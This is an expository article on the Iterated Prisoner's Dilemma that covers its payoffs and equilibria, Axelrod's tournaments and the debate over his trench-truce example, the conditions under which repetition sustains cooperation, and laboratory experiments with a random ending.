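# The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as a test of cooperation, and where its lessons stop applying

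## What is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, neither player knows what the other will choose. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study how self-interested agents might come to cooperate.

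Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, so the repeated game is as old as the single one. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences. Keeping silent counts as cooperating, because it means cooperating with the accomplice rather than the prosecutor, and confessing counts as defecting.

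### A single round

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Every worked example below uses these payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| Defect | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

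T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The exact numbers matter less than two conditions on them.

The first is that T > R > P > S. Because T is above R, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Because P is above S, a player also does better to defect against a defector. And because R is above P, mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. If R were not above P, there would be no dilemma, since the obvious best move would lead to a good result.

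The second condition is that 2R > T + S, which for the standard payoffs means 6 > 5. It rules out an escape by taking turns. Two players who alternate, one defecting while the other cooperates and then the reverse, collect 5 and 0 by turns and average 2.5 a round, which is worse than a steady 3. Raise T to 7 and the alternating pair averages 3.5, so mutual cooperation is no longer the best that the two can do together. The trouble would even reach into a single round: with T at 7, two players who each cooperate at random five times out of six expect about 3.08 points apiece. The condition therefore keeps the word "cooperation" attached to one outcome. (Some definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, leave it out or allow equality.)

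The columns of the table show that if the other player cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 5 and cooperating gives 3. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player does. A player can work this out from its own payoffs alone, without knowing the other player's payoffs, guessing their intentions, or assuming that they are rational.

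A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The single round has exactly one, mutual defection, where a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise its score from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player defects, the other can raise its score from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Randomising does not produce another equilibrium, because cooperating always scores less than defecting, so any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected score. At equilibrium each player gets 1 point, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

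The payoffs already include any concern a player has for the other, as Axelrod points out. If two friends care about each other enough that cheating feels worse than sharing, then T is not above R for them, and they are playing a different game. The two players' payoffs do not have to be equal or in the same units. For example, a journalist may receive a story, and the official who leaked it a sympathetic hearing. The argument holds as long as each player ranks the four outcomes in the stated order.

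### Playing it again

In a single round, a player chooses a move, such as "defect", but in a repeated game the player chooses a strategy. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move, or a probability of each move, to every possible history of play. For example, a player's strategy might be to defect if the other player defected in the previous round and to cooperate otherwise.

There are a great many of these. With two rounds, a complete rule has to specify a first move and then a reply to each of the four possible results of round one, which makes five binary choices and 32 strategies. With three rounds the number passes two million. Most of the literature gets by with a handful, and four of them are enough for now:

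- Always defect means defecting in every round, whatever has happened.
- Always cooperate is the same rule with the other move.
- Tit for tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.
- Grim trigger means cooperating until the other player defects once, and then defecting for ever.

Tit for tat and grim trigger never defect first, so they behave identically until the other player defects, and then they respond differently. A player who defects in round one of a ten-round game and cooperates from then on earns 29 points against tit for tat: 5 in the first round, 0 in the second, when tit for tat repays the defection, and 3 in each of the remaining eight. Against grim trigger, the same player earns 5 in the first round and nothing after that. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, describes grim trigger as the harshest available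 penalty for the smallest departure from cooperation. He adds that a player who doesn't know it is facing grim trigger finds out too late to adjust.

Players usually don't know in advance how long the game will last, so they can't tell whether the current round is the last. After each round there is a fixed chance that another follows, called the continuation probability and written δ (Axelrod uses w). In the worked examples δ is 0.9 unless stated otherwise, so the game has a one in ten chance of ending after any given round and lasts ten rounds on average. The chance of continuing doesn't depend on how many rounds have been played, so players about to start round fifty can still expect to play ten rounds, counting that one.

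δ can also represent impatience. If a player values a point in the next round at 0.9 points now, the total is the same as if there were a 0.9 chance of another round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9, so constant mutual cooperation, at 3 points a round, is worth 30. Axelrod gives both interpretations, since people care less about distant payoffs and may never meet again. At δ = 0 there is no second round, and the game is the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

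Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that the equilibria of the repeated game, unlike those of the single round, depend on the details of how the game is specified. When the length is fixed and both players know it, the only equilibrium outcome is inefficient, as in the single round. When the horizon is indefinite, all equilibria are still inefficient if the players discount the future heavily, but efficient equilibria become possible once they care enough about later rounds. "The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" is therefore a family of games, and a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies how the game ends.

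### Dominant in the round, dominant in the game

Defection is strictly dominant in every round of the repeated game, because every round has the same payoff table. But this does not make defecting in every round a dominant strategy for the whole game, and most of what is interesting about the repeated game comes from that difference.

Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round, when tit for tat is still cooperating, and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates earns 3 points in every round, for a total of 30. Compared with the cooperator, the defector earns 2 more points in the first round but 2 fewer in each later round, and so ends with 16 fewer points.

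The round-by-round argument fails because it ignores how a player's move can affect the other player's later moves. Dominance in the table compares two payoffs within one column, which means holding the other player's move fixed. That is valid within a round, because the players choose simultaneously and neither choice can affect the other. But against tit for tat, defecting now moves the defector into the right-hand column next round. The player is choosing between 5 now with a defecting partner next round and 3 now with a cooperating one, and the table for a single round doesn't show that comparison.

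Dominance in the whole game is accordingly a much stronger property. A strategy has it only if it is best against every possible strategy of the other player, over all the rounds together. The totals for ten rounds show how far always defecting falls short:

| Score of the strategy in this row | against always defect | against always cooperate | against tit for tat | against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
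| Always defect | 10 | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Always defecting does best in the first two columns, where the other player's later moves don't depend on what happened earlier, and worst in the last two, where they do. If the other player neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection, each round is a separate game and the single-round argument for defecting still holds, but it fails against a player who responds to earlier moves.

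Axelrod turned this into a general proposition that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player is using. His proof uses two opponents. The best reply to always defect is to defect every time. The best reply to grim trigger, which he calls permanent retaliation, is never to defect, provided that future rounds count for enough, so no single strategy is best against both. With δ at 0.9, which gives an expected length of ten rounds, this condition holds comfortably. Always defecting against grim trigger is worth 5 + 9 = 14, while cooperating throughout is worth 30. The proposition no longer holds when δ is low enough, and the threshold depends on the payoffs.

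In the ten-round example, a player who knows that round ten is the last can do slightly better than 30 against tit for tat by cooperating nine times and defecting at the end, for 27 + 5 = 32. The other player, if it reasons the same way, will also want to defect in round ten, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the length is known, always defecting on both sides is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point that the game could reach. This result describes what two rational players will do when each expects the other to be rational too. It does not make always defecting a dominant strategy, which would have to be best whatever the other player does. Even with a known length, a player who somehow knew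 that it was facing tit for tat would score 18 points less by defecting throughout than by defecting only in round ten.

Always defecting is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, but both players always defecting is still a Nash equilibrium at every δ, because a player whose partner will always defect can only lose by cooperating. Repetition makes other outcomes possible without ruling out mutual defection.

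### The conditions built into the standard version

The set-up makes several assumptions that are easy to miss because they are familiar. Axelrod stated most of them, and each rules out a way that real people get out of a dilemma or get deeper into one.

- Same partner. The two players meet each other in every round, recognise each other and remember. Neither has watched the other deal with third parties, so a player's only evidence about its partner is their own shared history.
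- Every move seen. After each round both know for certain what the other did. Before the round neither can know what the other is about to do.
- No messages. The players communicate through their moves alone. Axelrod thought that little hung on this, given the next condition: words with no action behind them would be too cheap to mean anything.
- No enforceable promises. A player cannot bind itself to a strategy, and cannot make a threat that it is then forced to carry out.
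- Equal power. Both have the same two moves and the same payoffs, and each can hurt the other equally: a defection costs the other player 3 points if it cooperated and 4 if it defected. Neither can eliminate the other or rewrite its payoffs. Axelrod treats the equal payoffs as a convenience that the theory can do without.
- No exit. A player stuck with a defector has to keep playing.

Changing even one of these conditions can alter the basic logic. For example, a player might be allowed to sit out a round for a payoff between P and R, say 2 points. Defection is then no longer dominant even in a single round, because against a defector it earns 1 point and sitting out earns 2. Mutual defection also stops being an equilibrium in this optional version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Researchers have relaxed many of the other conditions too. By 2000, Axelrod had a list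 of extensions that included exit, reputation, misunderstanding and hostages given as security for good behaviour.

Under these conditions, a player can mislead its partner about its future moves but not about its past ones. A player who plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth looks the same until then as one who would never defect. But if a player defects in round four, its partner will know. Axelrod lists uncertainty about what the other player actually did among the features of real interactions that the model leaves out. With the standard payoffs, a partner that cooperated in round four could detect the defection without seeing the move, provided it learns its own score, because it would receive 0 instead of 3.

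## Why is it so widely used to study cooperation?

Researchers first used the game to test a theory, then as a routine laboratory task, and from about 1980 for contests between computer programs. They chose it partly because it made research easier and partly because the results were worth having.

### From RAND to the tournaments

Flood and Dresher wanted a hard test for Nash's equilibrium, then a new idea, so they looked for a game in which equilibrium play would cost the players money. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in cents and favoured one side:

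| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row player defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds of a game in which defection was strictly dominant for both players. Constant defection would have earned the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The row player finished with 40 cents and the column player with 65. Their total of 105 cents was a little over halfway between the 50 cents that equilibrium play would have paid the pair and the 150 cents they could have earned. According to Rosser (2013), Williams tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

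Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people tend not to play Nash equilibria and instead look for a way to split the difference. Nash disagreed, in a comment that Flood printed. He argued that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one large game with many moves, because each player can react to what the other has done. Strictly, the only equilibrium of that game is constant defection. But Nash thought that a pair of strategies amounting to grim trigger on both sides was very nearly an equilibrium, and would be an exact one if the game had no known end. The pair is nearly an equilibrium because neither player can gain much by deviating from it. Against grim trigger, a player does best by defecting only in round one hundred, which adds half a cent to the row player's 50 cents and one cent to the column player's 100.

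Nash didn't believe that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred rounds. He expected the players to mostly cooperate, with a few defections to test each other and several more at the end, and he was struck by how little they had earned: "One would have thought them more rational." Rosser repeats a story that Nash was so upset by the players' failure to keep defecting that he turned away from game theory. That story doesn't fit well with Nash's printed comment, in which he faults the players for cooperating too little.

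He also proposed an experiment in which players would change partners and not learn each other's choices until the end. That would prevent players from reacting to earlier rounds and leave a hundred separate games. Flood and Dresher kept to their interpretation, but Roth recounts that in 1954 Nash and three co-authors similarly advised experimenters to avoid pairing the same players repeatedly, because they would treat a series of games as one.

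Later experimenters disagreed about how much people cooperate. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose textbook *Games and Decisions* introduced many readers to the game, had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played repeatedly, but some early experiments found little cooperation. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique, because economists and psychologists wanted to learn different things and ran their sessions differently.

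Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah made the repeated game a laboratory subject in its own right. For their book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), they had pairs of students play hundreds of rounds in a row and varied the payoffs. They also described simple rules of play, including one they named Simpleton, which repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones. In *2 × 2 games played once* (1972), Guyer and Rapoport called experimental games a standard technique for studying social interaction and cited a bibliography of about 1,000 items.

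Robert Axelrod learned about the game from Luce and Raiffa's textbook. In *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls that he wanted to know how to promote cooperation and saw the repeated game as a good "testbed". Experiments on students didn't satisfy him. The students used a lot of trial and error, sometimes out of boredom, and studying them was like watching beginners to learn how experienced people play chess. He then had a more expert subject, the social scientist James March, play against a program with a fixed strategy. March was delighted to be ahead after a few moves and didn't notice that he and the program were both scoring badly. Axelrod decided that he needed carefully designed strategies on both sides, covering every contingency, and he borrowed the format of the computer chess tournament to get them.

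| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14, plus a program that moved at random | 62, plus a program that moved at random |
| Entrants | Game theorists from five disciplines | Mostly computer hobbyists, with academics from eight disciplines |
| Length of each game | 200 rounds | Variable, with a median set at 200 rounds |
| Scoring | Standard payoffs, added up over all games | The same |
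| Winner | Tit for tat | Tit for tat |

Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. In a game of 200 rounds, constant mutual cooperation gives each side 600 points and constant mutual defection gives 200. In the second tournament, Axelrod gave every round roughly a one in 300 chance of being the last, so entrants could not know when a game would end. The game lengths he drew this way averaged 151 rounds. Entrants received the results of the first tournament and his analysis of them, so they knew which program they had to beat. Rapoport submitted tit for tat to both tournaments, and it was the simplest entry in each.

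Tit for tat won without outscoring any opponent. With the standard payoffs, a player gains on its partner only by defecting while the partner cooperates, which gains it 5 points each time. Tit for tat repeats its partner's moves one round late, so over a game it defects as often as the partner does, or one time fewer if the partner defects in the final round. It therefore finishes either tied or 5 points behind. It won on total score across all its games because it drew more cooperation from its partners than any other program did.

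Programs that tried to gain a few extra points often lost points as a result. One of them, Joss, played tit for tat except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. In the game against tit for tat that Axelrod prints, Joss did this in round six. Tit for tat defected in response in round seven, Joss did the same in round eight, and the two kept taking turns defecting, which lowered their average from 3 points a round each to 2.5.

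Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four properties:

- Nice: it is never the first to defect. In the second tournament 39 entries were nice, and Axelrod found that niceness predicted a program's score better than anything else did.
- Retaliatory: it answers a defection at once. Axelrod had expected that a more patient program would do better, and it didn't.
- Forgiving: after one answering defection, it goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does. Grim trigger is nice and retaliatory but never forgives. It came seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the worst result of any nice entry.
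- Clear: the other player can work out what it is doing, and can therefore see that cooperating pays.

A programmer can check the first three by reading the code. Clarity is harder to establish because it depends on what the other player can infer. All four also come from two particular sets of entrants, and whether the ranking would hold against others is a separate dispute.

The second win spread the game well beyond political science. Axelrod published a paper in *Science* with the biologist William Hamilton in 1981, and his 1984 book appeared in twelve languages. By 2000, Axelrod reported that other publications were citing the book more than 300 times a year. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015), the philosophers of science Northcott and Alexandrova counted almost 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1960 in JSTOR, a database of academic journals.

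### What makes it convenient and what makes it informative

Giving players only two options each round mainly makes the game easier to study. Experimenters can explain the rules in a few minutes and record 200 rounds as two rows of 200 letters. But players cannot cooperate halfway, as people in real dealings often do.

The game is also convenient because simulating it takes little computing power. Axelrod's second tournament produced about three million choices, though these only show how the submitted programs behave against each other. The game's simplicity makes such results easier to interpret. Axelrod points out that when a simulation gives a surprising result, researchers need to be confident that they understand everything that went into the model. They can be confident with this game because it has only two moves and four payoffs.

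The game is informative because individual and joint gain conflict. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff for the round whatever the other player does, so a researcher who observes cooperation has to look for a reason outside that round's payoffs. In many other games, cooperation needs no special explanation. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a player does best by cooperating as long as the other player does too, so two players may cooperate simply because they trust each other to.

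The game also provides an exact baseline for measuring cooperation. In a single round, or when both players know the number of rounds, the equilibrium cooperation rate is zero, so experimenters can measure any departure from it. Northcott and Alexandrova complain that the thousands of laboratory papers mostly study things outside the game, such as the players' friendship, their personalities or the labels on the moves. Their complaint is fair when the game is used to explain behaviour, but weaker when it is used to measure cooperation, because a fixed baseline lets experimenters see how much friendship adds. The baseline is much less useful when the game has no known end, since many cooperation rates are then possible in equilibrium.

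Researchers have given the same game to people, animals and computer programs, and lately to language models. Comparing their behaviour is informative only if they all face the same payoffs. A programmer can set what a program maximises, but an experimenter can set only how much money a person earns, not how much that person cares about the partner. With animals, researchers must infer even the payoffs.

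Sticklebacks approach a pike to inspect it, often in pairs, and a fish that hangs back lets its companion take the risk. Manfred Milinski put a single stickleback in front of a dummy pike and used a mirror to give it a false companion that either kept level or lagged behind. The fish usually went closer when its reflection kept level, which Axelrod takes as a strong hint of reciprocity. But Northcott and Alexandrova cite a 2002 biological review that casts doubt on whether predator inspection is a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. The review made the same judgement about lions defending territory and animals cleaning each other of parasites, and the only case in nature it accepted was a virus. Milinski's result may still be evidence that fish respond to a companion's behaviour. To compare it with tit for tat's score in a tournament, one would also have to know that a stickleback gains by letting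 a willing companion go ahead alone.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is probably also widely used because it is famous. Northcott and Alexandrova think it quite plausible that scholars often choose it for that reason when another game, such as the Stag Hunt, would fit their case better.

### The truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main historical case comes from the Western Front in the First World War. The historian Tony Ashworth had used letters, archives and interviews with veterans to document what soldiers called the live-and-let-live system. Between large battles, opposing units avoided doing each other much harm as long as the other side did the same. They did this for years, against their generals' orders.

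Axelrod argued that the opposing units were in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with holding fire as cooperation and shooting to kill as defection. Both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, so R was greater than P. Each also had a reason to do damage whatever the enemy did, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if the generals ordered a major battle in that sector, so T was greater than R and P was greater than S. The same units faced each other for long periods, so each could respond to what the other did.

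Many details of the trench truces fit the iterated game. French troops told a British officer that they fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. In 1915 a soldier wrote that it would be "child's play" to shell the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would stop British rations in return. Units showed how well they could shoot by firing at a harmless target, such as a barn. Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who began it.

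Axelrod's most striking evidence is that the truces collapsed after headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. A raid was hard to fake because it had to produce either prisoners or casualties, so the battalions had to make real attacks, and the other side retaliated.

The political scientist Joanne Gowa disputed the payoffs in a 1986 review of the book. The statistician Andrew Gelman made the case again about twenty years later in *Methodology as ideology*, and credited her with the point in a post for Good Authority, a political science site. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the core of his argument, which is that a soldier who fires makes himself a target because the enemy may shoot back at the place the shot came from. If so, T is below R, and a man already under fire also does better to keep his head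 down, so S is above P. Holding fire is then the better move whatever the enemy does, so the soldiers face no dilemma and tit for tat isn't needed to explain their restraint.

A reader of the blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod's Evolution of Cooperation* objected that the post's criticism ignores repetition, which was Axelrod's whole point. The reply was that soldiers would have had no individual incentive to risk their lives by shooting even if they had met only once. This answers the objection because repetition can only rescue cooperation that would fail in a single round.

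A better defence of Axelrod is that the players were units rather than individual soldiers. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books wrote that the opposing units faced the dilemma, while the men simply wanted to stay alive and unharmed. A battalion might gain from weakening the one opposite even though no rifleman gained by firing. The artillery's behaviour gives this view some support. Gunners shelling a supply road did not expose themselves as a rifleman did, yet the soldier of 1915 attributed their restraint to fear of reprisals. A wish to stay hidden also doesn't explain why the French answered each shot with two.

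These details show that restraint depended on what the other side did. A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires that a battalion would have gained by attacking an enemy that never hit back, which is less clear. The generals wanted attacks, but the soldiers were the ones holding fire. If the soldiers were tempted to attack only because of their orders, the main conflict was between the soldiers on both sides and their headquarters. The raids don't settle the matter. Axelrod argues that they destroyed the truces by setting off retaliation that nobody could dampen, but on Gelman's account they could have done so simply because headquarters could now check whether its men had attacked.

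Even if the payoffs were right, the question remains what the model added to Ashworth's history. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, points out that the two sides did not begin by being nice to each other. Tit for tat starts by cooperating, so a model built on it assumes cooperation from the start and doesn't explain how enemies came to stop shooting, which is what most needs explaining.

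Northcott and Alexandrova go through the case in more detail and find gaps almost everywhere:

- Retaliation was typically about three times as strong as the offence, while tit for tat repays one defection with one.
- Two players using tit for tat would never breach a truce, but breaches were common, and the soldiers had to develop ways of calming things down afterwards.
- Truces turned into rituals and acquired moral force, which made them much more durable. Axelrod saw this himself, and thought that the easiest way to model it would be to change the payoffs.
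- By Ashworth's estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time.

Some of these gaps are easier to fix. If players sometimes made mistakes, the game would produce breaches, and a more forgiving strategy could restore cooperation afterward. The last gap is the most serious because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under repetition, which makes the model equally compatible with a quiet sector and a violent one. Ashworth could say more about which sectors were quiet, because truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite troops.

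Northcott and Alexandrova also doubt that the model helped anyone to notice what mattered, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a short story in which the British high command orders a raid to obtain a prisoner or a corpse. A British soldier crosses to the German trench with a stray German dog and offers the dog and some money for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but they hand over the body of a man who has just died, on condition that the British bury him decently and call off the raid. The soldier who wrote the story understood why raids made truces impossible to keep, decades before anyone applied game theory to the case.

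This matters more because the repeated game has few successes besides the trenches. Arnold (2015) concludes in *How Models Fail* that thirty years of simulating the game produced practically no successful empirical applications. Northcott and Alexandrova likewise found very few detailed applications of the Prisoner's Dilemma to events outside the laboratory, and they regard Axelrod's account of the trenches as the best known and arguably the best.

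In his memoir, Axelrod writes that he thought of the trenches as a good way to illustrate his ideas and didn't expect the example to convince anyone, since he had picked it from a huge number of possible historical events. Many readers still found it compelling evidence. His 1984 book had encouraged them, because he wrote there that the chapter's main goal was to use the theory to explain how the truces started, how they lasted, why they broke down, and why few other wars had them. The chapter works well as an illustration, since it shows how enemies with no authority above them both could keep up restraint by answering in kind. To test the theory, he would have had to include the violent sectors too, and check whether truces were more common where the same units faced each other for longer.

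## When does repetition make cooperation rational?

Axelrod's explanation of the trench truces depends on the same units expecting to face each other for a long time. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, how long players must expect to keep playing for cooperation to be rational depends on the payoffs and on how each player would respond to a defection. The simplest case to calculate is the harshest response, grim trigger.

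### How likely another round has to be

Suppose that both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T in that round. After that both players defect for ever, so it earns P in every later round, and those rounds are worth δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

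Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the minimum δ for cooperation is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the players can expect at least one more round on average. At δ = 1/2 they can expect exactly one. Defecting later doesn't help either, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in every round.

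The threat is also credible, because a player can only lose by cooperating once the other has switched to permanent defection. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that each also defects permanently after its own first defection.

No other strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger can. A player who always defects earns at least P in each round, so no punishment can be worse than grim trigger's. When δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, there is still an equilibrium in which one player cooperates while the other defects, and they switch roles each round. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on, which is at least as good as 1 point in every round once δ reaches (P − S)/(T − P), or 1/4.

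Two players using tit for tat need a higher δ, because a player who defects against tit for tat can get back to mutual cooperation by accepting one round of retaliation. It earns T when it defects and S in the next round, when it cooperates and tit for tat repays the defection. Over those two rounds it gets T + δS, compared with R + δR from cooperating in both. Cooperating is at least as good when

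δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. The defection gains 2 points now and costs 3 points in the next round, if there is one.

A player can also repeat this and alternate between defecting and cooperating for the whole game, and the threshold is the same. Beyond that, the only other course to check is constant defection. Tit for tat's next move depends only on the player's last one, so the player's partner is always either about to cooperate or about to defect. Choosing one move for each of these situations leads to constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation. Their expected totals against tit for tat are:

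| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At δ = 0.6, always defecting earns a player less than cooperating, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. Making alternation unprofitable requires a higher δ than making constant defection unprofitable whenever T + S is greater than R + P, and here the sums are 5 and 4.

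Tit for tat has a different weakness above 2/3. Suppose that one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. The other is supposed to retaliate, and if both stick to the rule, they will then take turns defecting. With δ at 0.9, the retaliating player can expect 26.3 points from there on, but 30 if it lets the defection pass, so it does better not to retaliate. Tit for tat on both sides is a Nash equilibrium at this δ, but it isn't subgame perfect. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that tit for tat is generally not subgame perfect, apart from exceptional combinations of payoffs and δ.

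### The folk theorem

Constant cooperation and taking turns are only two of the many patterns that patient players can sustain. The general result is the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions:

- Feasible: some mixture of the four outcomes in the payoff table produces it.
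- Individually rational: each player gets more than it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means more than P, or 1 point a round.

Any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than mutual defection can be sustained in equilibrium if δ, the weight players give the next round relative to the current one, is close enough to 1. The players must also be able to see each other's moves, so the argument may fail when a player can hide a defection.

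The proof uses the same threat as before. In one unequal arrangement, the players repeat a three-round cycle. They both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player averages 3⅔ points a round and the column player 2. If either player departs from the cycle, both defect for ever.

Departing from the cycle gains a player at most 2 points, once. The column player then loses an average of 1 point a round for the rest of the game, and the row player loses more. If δ is close enough to 1, the expected loss is greater than the gain, so both players keep to the cycle. The column player is most tempted to depart in the second cooperative round, just before its turn to be exploited, but it keeps to the cycle if δ is at least about 0.74. The same reasoning applies to any other cycle in which both players average more than 1 point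 a round, and long enough cycles can come as close as one likes to any feasible pair of payoffs.

The folk theorem identifies possible equilibria but gives no reason to expect equal cooperation over the unequal cycle, or either of them over mutual defection, which is an equilibrium at every δ. With δ at 0.9, there is even an equilibrium where the players cooperate only in every fifth round. In their survey of the experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". They also criticise the common response of assuming that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

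### The risk of cooperating alone

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that each player is sure the other is using grim trigger. A player who isn't sure has to consider the risk of cooperating with a constant defector. With δ at 0.9, using grim trigger instead of always defecting gains 16 points if the partner also uses grim trigger, and loses 1 point if the partner always defects. Grim trigger is the better choice if the player thinks the chance that its partner is using it is more than about 6%. At δ = 0.75 the necessary chance is 20%, and at δ = 0.6 it is 50%. At δ = 0.5 the player would have to be certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette call this minimum probability the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, because it measures the range of beliefs for which defecting is the best choice.

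Economists call cooperation risk dominant when grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks both kinds of partner equally likely. In terms of the payoffs, this requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 with the standard payoffs. S appears in this condition but not in the threshold for grim trigger. If S fell from 0 to −15, the equilibrium threshold would remain 1/2, but the threshold for risk dominance would rise to 0.9. If players think about risk in this way, lowering S should make them cooperate less even when the same equilibria exist.

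### What people do when the end is uncertain

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan were the first to use a random ending in a laboratory experiment, in 1978. Their subjects played one repeated game at each of three values of δ, against a program with a fixed strategy. First-round cooperation was 19% at δ = 0.105, 30% at 0.5 and 36% at 0.895. In a second experiment, first-round cooperation was lower at the highest δ than at the middle one. Roth later described the evidence on repetition as equivocal.

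A later design let people learn from several games and gave much clearer results. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with a random ending to single rounds and to games of a fixed length. Cooperation was four times as high at δ = 0.75 as in single rounds. It was also higher under a random ending than in fixed games of the same expected length, so the number of rounds was not the only cause. Most subjects also understood the random ending. When Dal Bó asked how long they expected a game to last, their guesses averaged 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, and the correct answers were 2 and 4.

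In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave their subjects far more experience. Each of the 266 New York University undergraduates played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with partners randomly reassigned after every game. In all conditions, T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. The table orders the six conditions by how often subjects cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

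| δ | R | Lowest δ for a cooperative equilibrium | Necessary belief that the partner will cooperate | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | Defecting is always better | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was lowest in the one condition with no cooperative equilibrium. There it fell from 29% near the start to under 6% after more than a hundred rounds, about as low as in single-round experiments. But a cooperative equilibrium was not enough to sustain cooperation. In the two conditions where players needed a belief of more than 70%, cooperation fell from 31% to 22% over the same period, while it rose from 47% to 71% in the three where they needed less than half.

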